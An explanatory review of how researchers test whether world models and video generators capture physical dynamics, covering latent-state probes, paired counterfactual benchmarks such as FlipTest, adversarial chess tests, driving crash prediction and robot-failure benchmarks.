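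The second condition is necessary because, as with collapse, a model could score 100% while omitting almost everything. For example, it could store only the ball's colour, which never changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also use probes to check whether the latent state contains the position and velocity. Good probe scores support the second condition but don't guarantee it.

#### High rewards from poor rollouts

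The researchers tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the controller has to swing a pendulum upright. In CartPole, it has to swing a pole upright by moving the cart the pole is attached to. In Reacher, it has to move a two-part arm to a target. For each combination of task, model type and input (camera images or the true state), they trained four models from different random seeds. They measured consistency on 1,000 new recordings per task.

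None of the three types solved the tasks from images by modelling the dynamics faithfully. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, compares them with a new model trained to predict many steps at once. The table shows average consistency one second ahead and the reward out of 1,000 for each task. The world2vec row is for the more successful of the model's two versions.

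| Model, trained on images | Consistency after 1 second | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though its latent predictions were poor after one second. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on reward permits shortcuts that work for the task, and that the parts of the system that choose actions may compensate for errors in the learned dynamics. On CartPole, world2vec produced consistent rollouts but earned a low reward. A high reward is therefore weak evidence that a rollout will correctly predict anything else, such as whether the cart hits a glass.

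Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's probe results partly explain the poor rollouts. The researchers expressed each probe's error as a percentage of a control network's error, where the control was trained on shuffled labels. Position errors were between 0 and 7% in most conditions. Velocity errors were between 3 and 22%, and were much larger for models trained on images than for those trained on the true state.

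To test whether velocity was the cause, the researchers gave the models the true velocities along with the images in CartPole. This raised TD-MPC2's consistency after 10 steps from 29.6% to 80.8% but didn't help DreamerV3. A variable that a probe can read can still go wrong quickly. In a version of TD-MPC2 that received one image and the true velocities, the probe's velocity error was only 1.8%, but consistency fell from 79.5% after 10 steps to 5.0% after 30 steps (0.6 seconds). This version still earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 of the version trained on the true state.

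Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also gave models CartPole's true state, scrambled in a way that can in principle be reversed exactly. LeWM solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two. Its observations still contained all the necessary information, so an extra sensor could not have fixed the failure.

#### Perfect probes with faulty dynamics

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed the clearest case against relying on probes, and they did it without a learned model. Their CartPole planner used the true simulator to preview actions, and its "latent state" was the true state, so a probe scored a perfect 1 by definition. They then added random errors to the previews. The probe score stayed at 1 because the starting state was still correct, but consistency and reward fell as the errors grew.

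A second version kept the dynamics exact and added errors to the encoding instead. Small initial errors grew during the rollout, so consistency collapsed. The probe score stayed high, and the reward could too. A low consistency score therefore doesn't identify which part of the model is at fault or show that the fault matters for the task.

An error in a minor variable can also have little effect on the score, because the score weights each number in the latent state by how much that number varies. Similarly, a small object can have little effect on a training loss.

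Schmidt and colleagues found consistency without completeness in the other version of world2vec. On CartPole, training it to predict 40 steps ahead instead of one raised consistency, which measures how well the model predicts its own latent state, from 0% to 88.9%. Completeness, the share of the true state's variation that a probe could recover, rose only from 38.4% to 38.9%.

### Testing where nobody knows the true state

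Schmidt and colleagues point out that measuring latent rollout consistency requires only recorded observations and actions. A developer could therefore measure it on recordings from a real robot or car, and a low score would be a reason to distrust long rollouts. But a high score wouldn't rule out omissions, and checking the second condition requires a record of the true state. A simulator provides that record, but in the real world people have measurements only of the quantities they chose to record.

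Scoring an edit also requires knowing what would have happened in the edited world. A program can calculate this for Othello and Rayworld, but nobody can refilm the same second of a street scene with one pedestrian a metre further left.

Developers can still use simulated environments to find out which probes and editors give correct answers before trying them on models of the open world. But success in one environment may not carry over to another. In Othello, changing only the rule for placing discs, and not the architecture or editing method, reduced the index for probe inversion from +0.82 to +0.35.

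## Can omissions be found from the model's outputs alone?

Probing or editing a model's internal states requires access to its internal numbers, which the developers of many large video generators do not publish. But anyone who can run a model can compare its predictions for different histories. By the standard of causal states, a model should make the same predictions for two histories if and only if they have the same possible futures. For example, it should predict the same path for two otherwise identical balls with the same position and velocity, even if only one has just bounced off a wall.

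### Comparing a model with a complete set of rules

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this principle into two tests for models that predict the next item in a sequence, such as a move in a game. The tests draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s, which concerns systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are allowed after both, so when two histories lead to different states, at least one continuation is allowed after only one of them.

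That continuation may be several steps long, so a test of the next step alone can miss a serious omission. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. Yet if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the model's next move is legal in more than 99% of states, because few columns are ever full. Two boards might differ only in column 3, with room for one more disc on the first board and two more on the second. One disc in column 3 is legal on both boards, but two are legal only on the second, so a test must look at least two moves ahead to tell the boards apart.

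The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. The model fails if it accepts a continuation after one history and rejects it after the other. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states, and looks at the shortest continuations that are allowed after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of continuations the model distinguishes in this way that are actually allowed after the first history but not the second. In both tests, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

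Low recall is a sign of an omission, because it means the model fails to distinguish states that differ. A failed compression test shows the opposite problem, where the model's predictions depend on something that doesn't affect the future, such as the route a taxi took to a junction.

Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and one from random walks.

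| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, since every model made some errors. The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, although it had failed the compression test for half the states. In this small comparison, missing distinctions reduced the share of valid routes much more than false distinctions did.

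The tests also separated two Othello models that had looked similar on older measures. The model trained on synthetic games had a recall of 1.00, and the one trained on championship games had a recall of 0.27. When 10% of moves were replaced at random, the first model made only legal moves in 97% of games, and the second did so in 5%.

The 1% threshold is a weakness of both tests. A model trained on shortest routes can be expected to give a legal but roundabout turn a very low probability, so a rejected turn may be unlikely under the model rather than impossible. The detour results don't have this problem, because they depend only on the turns the model produces.

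### Searching for histories that make a model fail

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, also judge a model only by its choices. They call a chess model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal history, so one illegal choice proves it unsound. They trained 24 models, using six collections of games and four training objectives. Each model then played black against adversaries that made only legal moves and tried to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective adversary picked the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

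None of the 24 models was sound. Models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. But the adversary provoked an illegal move in 97% of 1,000 games against a model trained to predict the next move in ten million random games. An opponent that played random legal moves provoked one in 67%.

A model trained on 16 million human games seemed sounder because the adversary beat it in only about 39% of games that began with openings from its training data. That rate rose to 67% after 20 random legal moves and to 86% after 60. The model had apparently done well partly because its games stayed close to its training games. Testers who start only from familiar situations would overestimate such a model.

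Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from each model's last layer, then used an adversary designed to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. In models trained on the three largest collections, only 2–19% of the illegal moves this adversary provoked would have been legal on the board the probe read. The rest were illegal even on that board. The researchers conclude that the board found by the probe has little influence on the chosen move. However, a model may already have chosen its move by the last layer, so a copy of the board in an earlier layer could still have influenced it.

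Researchers can search for counterexamples without suspecting a particular omission, but they need a program that can check whether any given continuation is legal. Such programs exist for chess games and routes on a street map, but not for events in a kitchen. Researchers who test video models have therefore built situations in which they know what should happen.

### FlipTest: small changes that reverse the outcome

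Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, built a benchmark called FlipTest from scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. Each scene s has a margin m(s), a number whose sign determines whether an event happens:

y(s) = 1 if m(s) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

For a box at the edge of a desk, the margin is how far its centre of mass is past the edge. In one pair of pictures, the centre of mass of a 20 cm cube is 2.9 cm inside the edge in the first and 2.9 cm past it in the second. The pictures look almost the same, but the box falls only in the second.

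The benchmark has 1,680 starting frames and 25 tasks with objects such as seesaws, dominoes, balls in pipes and poured water. Ten tasks use a physics simulator. Luo and colleagues call the other 15 real, but they filmed only 59 of the 300 frames in these tasks. The rest are edited photographs or synthetic stills. An edit can make the correct answer obvious, for example by changing which of two cups a hand is holding, but the edited scene has no recording of what happened next.

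The tests have three levels:

1. **Minimal pairs.** A model receives two frames on opposite sides of the boundary, and solves the pair only if it predicts both outcomes correctly. Random guessing solves 25% of pairs, and always giving the same answer solves none. There are 300 pairs.
2. **Same-side controls.** Four frames have margins of −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ. Each step changes the picture by the same amount, but only the middle step changes the outcome. Selective sensitivity is the share of middle steps at which the prediction flips, minus the share of outer steps at which it flips. There are 150 groups of four.
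3. **Dense sweeps.** Thirty frames of one scene run from one side of the boundary to the other, to find out where and how sharply the prediction changes. There are 16 such scenes.

The controls are needed because a model could solve some pairs by changing its prediction at random, or whenever anything in the picture changes.

#### Results for eleven video models

Each model received a starting frame and a prompt that named the possible outcomes, and generated one video. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. No model did better on the simulated pairs. Specialised training didn't help much. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super averaged 13.7%, about the same as a general video generator, and two models made for robotics averaged 8.0% and 6.3%.

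Selective sensitivity was between −0.07 and +0.07 for all 11 models, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words from the same frames, changed its answer at 61% of middle steps and 15% of outer steps, giving it a selective sensitivity of +0.46.

A score near zero can hide a weak response, however. Suppose a model shows the box falling with probability p just inside the boundary and q just past it, with no other change on either side. Because the model samples each video separately, its expected selective sensitivity is

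p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (q − p)².

If the probability rises from 40% to 60%, the score is only 0.04. The sweeps are better at revealing such a response, but in the three video models that Luo and colleagues tested this way, the event was at most 6 percentage points more likely past the boundary than before it. For two vision-language models, the differences were 58 and 62 points, although their answers began to change too early.

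#### Is 25% a fair comparison?

Two vision-language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, watched each generated video and chose the outcome it showed, or "unclear". A video counted as correct only if both judges chose the true outcome. Adding up the published results for all 11 models gives these totals:

| Result for a pair | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes correct | 60 | 307 |
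| Same outcome in both videos | 857 | 912 |
| Different outcomes, not both correct | 42 | 55 |
| A video was unclear or the judges disagreed | 691 | 376 |
| Total | 1,650 | 1,650 |

The 25% expected from random guessing assumes that every video has a clear outcome, but 42% of the simulated pairs and 23% of the real ones failed because a video was unclear or the judges disagreed. Among the remaining pairs, the models solved 6% of the simulated ones, still far below 25%, and 24% of the real ones, about the same as random guessing.

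Even a score below 25% doesn't mean that a model has less information than a coin flip. Random guesses would get more pairs right than a model that usually shows the same outcome in both videos, because the guesses vary more. A fairer measure counts only the pairs where a model's two videos showed different outcomes. The models were right on 307 of 362 such real pairs (85%), so they were clearly responding to something relevant, but on only 60 of 102 simulated pairs (59%), which could easily be luck. Luo and colleagues suggest that real pictures contain familiar cues, such as a cup visibly hanging over a table edge. The simulated pairs are therefore the better test of whether a model measures the margin.

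The judges also make mistakes. They agreed with each other on 86% of videos, and Gemini 3.6 Flash agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of 600. If its errors were spread evenly, it would pass only about 62% (0.79²) of pairs from a model whose videos were always right, so a score of 100% is probably unattainable. Both judges belong to the same family as the top-ranked video model, so repeating the scoring with another company's judges would be useful. But errors of this size can't explain flat responses across the sweeps, because the judges would have to misread videos differently on each side of the boundary to hide a large change.

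#### Seeing, predicting or drawing?

To produce the right video, a model must perceive the state, predict the outcome and draw it. Luo and colleagues tried to separate these steps by giving the same frames to systems that skip some of them. Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model, doesn't have to draw anything. Answering directly, it solved 87.3% of the real pairs and 74.2% of the sweep frames, but only 38% of the sweep frames closest to the boundary. When it wrote and ran code to measure the picture, it solved 93.3% of the real pairs and made only three mistakes on the 480 sweep frames.

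Another version also rebuilt each scene in a physics simulator and ran it, which changed the answer in only 4 of 761 cases. The starting frame therefore usually contains enough information to predict the outcome, and the prediction is easy once a system has measured the frame.

To test whether the video models could draw the correct outcome when given it, the researchers stated it in the prompts. For example, they replaced "the box either stays or falls" with "the box falls". Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 then solved 73.7% of all pairs, up from 18.3%. Only one judge scored these videos, which makes passing easier, but this explains little of the increase, since using one judge would have raised the model's original score on real pairs only from 31.3% to 34.7%. The model could evidently draw many outcomes that it had failed to choose. It still failed 26% of pairs even when the prompt gave the answer,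 so some failures come from drawing or from how the videos are judged.

Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the state. Their experiments show that the information is in the picture and that other systems can extract it, but not that the video models fail to extract it. A model might represent the overhang correctly and not use it when generating the fall. A prompt that gave the overhang in centimetres but not the outcome could help separate these explanations. The prompt for the simulated box already included the fact that the outcome depends on how far the box overhangs, and no model solved any of those pairs.

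### Changing the instructions instead of the picture

A planner usually needs to compare several actions from the same starting point. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can support such comparisons, using 319 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a starting frame from a real driving or robot recording and differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car brakes gently or hard. A vision-language model checks whether the two videos generated from them show the right difference in action, diverge in a physically plausible way, keep the same background and differ in outcome as they should.

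Grok Imagine had the highest average over these four checks, 51.7%. This figure overstates performance, because a model that ignores the changed detail and generates the same video twice would pass the background check every time. On one overtaking task, HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the background check in every pair and the other three checks in none, for an average of 25%. The outcome check alone is more useful for finding omissions. Grok Imagine passed it in 45.1% of pairs, and the four open-source models in 11–17%.

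On average, the nine models got the outcome right in 40.4% of pairs that changed the force or degree of an action, but in only 14.2% of those that changed surface friction and 7.4% of those that changed an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond better to changes with obvious visible effects. Friction and mass are also hard or impossible to see in the starting frame, so the model must take them from the text.

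Cai and colleagues argue that paired tests reveal failures that are invisible in single videos, but such failures seem to be rare in this benchmark. Both videos passed every individual check in 314 cases, and the outcome comparison failed in about 26 of them (8.3%). The nine models had over 2,000 outcome failures in total, so nearly all of them occurred in pairs where at least one video had a fault detectable without the comparison.

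Stating the outcome in the prompt helped much less here than in FlipTest. It raised Grok Imagine's outcome score from 45.1% to 52.0%, although the two figures may not cover the same pairs. Cai and colleagues infer that much of the failure lies in drawing the outcome. But the two benchmarks tested different models, and their tasks also differ. A FlipTest video only has to show which of two events happens, while a What-If World pair may have to show one car stopping sooner than another. So the share of failure that comes from drawing seems to depend on the model and the task.

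#### Scoring without a model as judge

*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), by Li, Xu and colleagues, compares pairs without using a model as the judge. Its benchmark, CausalCascade, contains 50 simulated chain reactions and 2,832 variants in which one object is missing, moved, resized or given a different mass. Changing an object's mass doesn't alter the starting picture, so the prompt has to state the change. The simulator shows which motion should change and which should stay the same, and a program measures how well the motion in the generated videos overlaps with the simulator's results.

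All nine models in the study scored poorly. For motion that should have stayed the same, the best overlaps were only about 0.25–0.30 out of 1. But overlap is a harsh measure, because a ball that takes a slightly different path can score close to zero. Even without an intervention, the average overlap with the simulator was 0.19, and it fell to 0.04 when the motion also had to occur at the right time. Low scores on the paired tests therefore reflect both a failure to respond to the change and a general failure to predict motion accurately.

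### Changes that continue out of view

A model can also omit what happens out of view. If a tap fills a glass while the camera points elsewhere, the glass should be fuller when the camera returns. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) test this in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* with StEvo-Bench, a set of 225 tasks in which an object blocks the view, the lights go out or the camera turns away during a process. None of the nine models they scored succeeded in more than 10% of the videos that hid the process as instructed. For Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process advanced in 84.6% of cases when it stayed in full view, but in only 17.4% when something hid it. These two models can therefore generate the change, but usually fail to continue it out of sight. Models with a controllable camera did worse and tended to freeze the scene, perhaps because their training data included many camera movements through static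 scenes.

### Why a failed pair doesn't identify the cause

A paired test can detect that a model's prediction doesn't respond to a variable the tester chose to change. It can't show whether the variable is absent from the latent state or present but unused. A model with no record of a box's overhang and one that records it accurately but always generates a fall would fail the test in the same way. Telling them apart requires probing and editing the latent state.

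Passing a pair is also limited evidence. The model may have used a cue that happened to change along with the variable, as seems likely for some of FlipTest's real pictures. It may respond to a change of 5 cm but not to one of 5 mm. It may also leave out anything that was the same in both frames. For example, if no box in the test is glued to its desk, a model can pass every pair without representing glue. FlipTest uses mostly familiar objects, so it reveals little about how models handle unusual tools or rare collisions.

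Some variables matter only in combination. Oil on a spatula may make no difference while the spatula is level but a large difference when it tilts, so comparing a level spatula with and without oil would not reveal that a model leaves out the oil. For 20 variables with two settings each, changing one at a time from a single starting scene takes 20 comparisons. Testing every combination takes 2²⁰ scenes, or just over a million, and still covers only the variables somebody thought to include.

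## Which rare objects and outcomes do the models replace with common ones?

In studies of crashes, failed grasps and unusual tools, world models often replaced the rare case with what is frequent in their training data. A rare danger therefore tends to be predicted as an ordinary, safe event, whereas random errors would give a planner some false alarms as well as some false all-clears. In paired tests such as FlipTest, video models often showed the same outcome twice, but whether it was the more common outcome can't be determined from a count of failed pairs.

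### Copying the closest example

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) provided early evidence in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, first posted in 2024. They trained video generators of increasing size on videos of geometric shapes moving in a 2D simulator according to laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. The simulator let them make as many training videos as they wanted. The models were accurate within the range of their training data and improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements, but they failed outside the training range.

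In unfamiliar cases, the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour mattered most in deciding which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. Suppose a model that has seen only red balls and blue squares is given a picture of a blue ball. Because colour matters more than shape, the blue square is the closer match, and the model may turn the ball into a square.

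The order is unhelpful for planning, because velocity determines where an object goes and colour usually doesn't. Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for video models to discover physical laws. Their experiments used narrow, artificial data and models that are now two years old, so the results are better evidence of how this kind of error arises than of how often current models make it.

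### Collisions that never happen

Driving data contain few collisions because the people who record them are careful drivers who resolve most conflicts before anyone crashes. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison points out that the recordings do include dangerous moments, but nearly all of them end safely. The team calls this survivorship bias.

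Suppose a gap closes dangerously 1,000 times in the recordings, and the driver brakes in time 999 times. A model that predicts one crash in 1,000 such moments is right if drivers behave as usual. But a planner may need a prediction of what happens if the car does not brake, and the recordings contain only one example of that. More recordings of the same drivers would mostly add cases where they brake in time.

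The Wisconsin team tested this with 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents involving the car with the camera. Each model received one frame and the car's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move. The team started the predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact, then labelled the generated videos by eye without knowing which model had made them. Vista and GEM, two existing driving models, rarely showed a collision at any of the four starting times. The team's own model, NWM, was also trained on accident videos.

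| Share of videos that show a collision | Vista | GEM | NWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accident scenes, 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| 50 ordinary clips from the accident dataset | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 clips from nuScenes, a routine driving dataset | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

The danger is usually visible in the frame half a second before impact, so a distant and uncertain future can't explain the misses. Vista's and GEM's videos left out the collision in four ways. Most often, the camera car left the path it had been given, for example by stopping short. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at the same speed so the gap never closed, or the scene froze or fell apart. These first two kinds of error together accounted for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In the remaining misses, the other road user changed speed or direction, or vanished. In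 one scene where a van crossed in front of the camera car, the van disappeared in Vista's video and the car stopped in GEM's.

A vanishing van is the most obvious omission, but a simulated car that leaves its given path may be worse for a planner. When the model simulates braking in place of driving on, and the braking ends safely, the planner wrongly rates driving on as safe.

Vista dates from 2024 and GEM from 2025, so their scores don't describe the best driving models of late 2026. The comparison also favours NWM, because the test scenes came from the same accident dataset as about half of its training samples. The three models differ in other ways too, so the gap between 12% and 86% doesn't measure the effect of accident videos alone.

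#### Giving other road users more weight

NWM's training loss also puts extra weight on the parts of the picture that contain other road users, which an ordinary loss tends to neglect because they are small. The Wisconsin team drew boxes around people and vehicles, compressed the boxes in the same way as the video, and used the result to set a weight for each compressed number:

W = 1 + Ā.

Here Ā is zero where there is no road user and positive where there is one. Every number has a weight of at least 1, so training still pushes the model to draw the rest of the scene well.

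The formula as printed emphasizes road users only slightly. The team scales Ā so that its squares add up to 1 over all 64,000 positions in a clip (25 frames of 40 × 64 positions). If road users evenly cover 1% of these, Ā is 1/√640 at each, and their weight rises from 1 to about 1.04. When the team removed the extra weight in a test with prescribed paths for other road users, the generated vehicles and pedestrians followed those paths less closely. The model did not have to anticipate a collision in that test, so the accident videos may explain most of NWM's success at doing so.

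#### The price of expecting accidents

Crash clips made up 41% of NWM's training samples, a far larger share than in real driving. The model's 8% false collision rate on ordinary clips from the accident dataset suggests that it mostly did not learn to show crashes everywhere, or in anything that looks like dashcam footage. But these clips came from before anything abnormal had happened, so the rate doesn't measure how often the model turns a near miss into a crash.

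When crashes are rare, even a low rate of false collisions can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one ordinary clip in 10,000 ends in a crash, and the model shows a false collision in 1% of the others. In 10,000 clips, it would show about 100 false crashes and at most one real crash. This might be acceptable for planning if a false alarm only causes unnecessary braking, but the video could not be used to estimate crash risk.

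The team also tested whether better predictions led to better choices. It used 200 scenes from the NAVSIM driving benchmark in which two driving systems proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959. Choosing by Vista's videos scored 0.637, and choosing by NWM's scored 0.783.

In a second test, a research van approached a pedestrian dummy on a cart, and the planner had to choose between driving on and braking. Before the dummy began to cross, Vista's videos led to the right choice in all 30 decisions. NWM's did so in 27 and led to braking too early in the other three. Once the dummy was crossing, NWM's videos led to braking in all 30 decisions, but Vista's did so in only nine. In one of Vista's videos, the dummy stayed at about the same distance while the van kept moving. NWM takes about 23 seconds to generate each video, so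 it can't yet guide a moving car.

### Missed grasps and misplaced failures

Robot recordings can contain many more failures, because failing to grasp a piece of fruit does little harm. For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. About 40% of the attempts failed. They gave each world model the first observation and the recorded actions, then compared its video with what really happened. In one example, the gripper missed the fruit, but the model's video showed it picking the fruit up.

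This is one example, not a measured rate, and the main scores combine such errors with errors in the opposite direction, as in another example where the real robot closes all the drawers but the model leaves one open. The scores also suggest that long rollouts go wrong in ways unrelated to a bias toward showing success. A model that showed every attempt succeeding would get the outcome right about 60% of the time. Over full recordings of about two minutes from one of the robots, four of the five models scored only 33% to 42% for correct outcomes, and the best, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 60%.

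The models reproduced the robot's movements much better than the effects of those movements. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the position of the robot's arm, but 45.4 for the objects it handled. The actions given to the model describe how the arm moves, but the model has to predict whether the gripper makes contact with the objects and how they move as a result. A viewer who sees the arm move correctly may therefore trust the rest of the video too much.

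*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models show when a robot's controller will start to fail. The researchers first ran controllers in an ordinary simulator and found 60 pairs of similar conditions that differed only in an object's position, orientation or size, but whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran the same controllers inside seven world models. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the change in success rate.

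In one case, a controller succeeded every time with a bottle turned to −60° and never with the bottle at −80°. Of seven world models, four predicted a higher success rate at −80°, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. A developer relying on any of them would have missed most or all of the problem.

Chance can't explain these results, because repeated runs in the simulator reproduced the changes to within about two percentage points on average. The models respond too weakly to conditions that matter, which makes a controller look less sensitive to them than it is. Their predictions aren't necessarily optimistic, though, because a model that predicted failure under every condition would also understate all 420 changes.

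The models also replaced one kind of failure with another. When a controller called FastWAM sorted blocks by size in the simulator, 66% of its runs failed while it was grasping the small block and 16% while it was placing a block. In the world model DreamDojo, 6% failed during that grasp and 46% during placement, so a developer relying on it would have tried to fix the wrong movement. Across the seven models, the estimated frequencies of planning and execution errors were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for repeated simulator runs. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these errors with how often each failure appears in the training data, so it is unclear whether the substituted failures were the more common ones.

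### A book for a hammer and a sponge for a knife

The effect of rarity is easier to isolate when the task stays the same and only the tool changes. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for 80 tasks, each with one regular tool, two unusual tools that would work and two that would not. For example, a person can drive in a nail with a hammer or, less conveniently, a heavy book, but cannot cut a carrot with a sponge.

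The researchers prompted image and video generators to show what would happen with each tool. Human raters then used a checklist to judge whether the tool acted on the object properly and whether the object ended up in the right state. For an impossible tool, the task should usually fail. The table shows the average share of checklist items that each video model satisfied.

| Video model | Regular tool | Unusual tool that works | Tool that cannot work |
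|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| Sora 2 | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Wan 2.2 | 51% | 28% | 30% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 47% | 34% | 20% |

Some errors were clear substitutions, in which the generator showed the usual end of a task although the tool could not have produced it. A sponge cut a carrot as if the sponge were rigid, and a walnut cracked without any visible force. The opposite error was common with unusual tools that should have worked. A book might strike a nail repeatedly without driving it in, or bend like a soft object. The models therefore seem to associate success with familiar pairs of tool and task more than with properties such as hardness.

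Stating the correct result in the prompt barely helped the four video models, changing their average score by about three points for regular tools and by less for the others. In FlipTest, however, it had greatly improved a newer model's score.

The falling scores measure other errors as well as substitution. Sora 2's score for including the right objects, with the right properties and layout, also fell, from 83% with regular tools to 53% with unusual ones and 48% with impossible ones. A video loses points for showing a hammer instead of a book, which replaces a rare object with a common one, but also for showing a badly drawn book. The video models in this comparison were about a year old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

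### The request with its difficult part deleted

Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, asked a video generator for a rare scene, a tall sandcastle that a wave washes completely flat. The video showed a realistic sandcastle on a beach, but no wave. When they asked only for a tall sandcastle on a beach, they got the same scene. They concluded that a failed video is a good video of an easier request, the original without its difficult part.

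They studied three kinds of difficult request. One combines things that rarely occur together, such as snow and a beach. Another excludes something, such as vehicles from a highway. The third requires an event late in the video, such as the wave. As a check, they generated one video from a shortened request in each of eight categories for each kind. A judge found the expected simpler scene in all eight late-event cases and six of the eight rare combinations. They could learn little about exclusions this way, because a video of a highway may happen to contain no vehicles. The samples are small, and they give more direct evidence about what shortened requests produce than about whether failed videos in general look the same.

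#### Is the rare part missing or just weak?

A video without snow could mean that the model cannot draw a snowy beach, or that the word "snowy" had too little influence. Kang and Zwicker measure that influence with a score they call demand. At each step in which the generator removes noise, the researchers obtain three predictions of that noise from the same noisy video: one for the full request (e_full), one for the shortened request (e_short) and one with no text at all (e_none). Demand is the average over the early steps of

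‖e_full − e_short‖ / ‖e_full − e_none‖.

Demand is the size of the change that the difficult part of the text makes to the prediction, divided by the size of the change that the whole text makes. If adding the wave changes the prediction by 2 units and the whole text changes it by 10, demand is 0.2. A value near zero means the wave has almost no effect on the model's prediction.

In all three generators tested, requests for rare combinations and late events had lower demand when they failed than when they succeeded. The relationship was weak, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.35. Requests that excluded something had higher demand when they failed. The researchers suggest that mentioning vehicles makes the model more likely to draw them, even after the word "no".

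They then raised the guidance scale, a setting that multiplies the influence of the text. In one generator, Mochi, this lowered the failure rate for rare combinations from 47% to 30% and repaired 54% of the videos that had failed. Mochi could therefore generate many of the scenes it had replaced. Raising the scale did not reduce failures for exclusions or late events. The scale applies equally to every frame, so it can't make a wave arrive at a particular time.

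These failure rates come from requests written to be difficult, and the guidance scale had a different effect in a second generator. Demand also requires a person to identify the difficult part and write the shortened request.

### Adapting a model to a few rare clips

A developer who knows which rare object is missing can train the model on a few examples of it. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *M4World* for trucks that haul large trees. From behind, the branches hide almost the whole truck, so it looks very different from an ordinary vehicle. The researchers had fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving data.

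They adapted their driving world model separately for each rare case. Half of the training samples came from the rare clips and half from ordinary driving, so that the model would not forget ordinary driving. To limit any damage from training on so few examples, they left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of added weights for a few hundred steps. A user could then choose where a tree-hauling truck should appear and describe it in words and pictures.

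The adapted model generated 500 ten-second clips of these trucks. The researchers added them to 50,000 real clips and trained a separate system to detect road users. The detector found 1% of the 99 labelled appearances of tree-hauling trucks in the test data when trained without the generated clips, and 69.7% when trained with them. Its average score on ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%.

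This is a large improvement for very little real data, but the improvement is in a detector trained on the generated clips. It doesn't show that the world model can predict how such a truck will behave in a new scene. The 99 appearances may also show only a few different trucks, since there were so few real clips.

The researchers had to know about the trucks already to find the clips, describe the trucks, decide where to place them and label them in the test data. Cheng and colleagues note that developers usually define such cases one at a time. The detector's average score on the ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because it was almost the same whether the detector found 1% of the trucks or 69.7%.

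This one-at-a-time approach needs to be replaced because rare things can be common as a group. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare object, each kind appears in one clip in a million, and no two appear together. Then one clip in 100 contains a rare object. If a developer adapts the model to 50 of these kinds, the share of clips with an object the model hasn't learned falls only from 1% to 0.995%.

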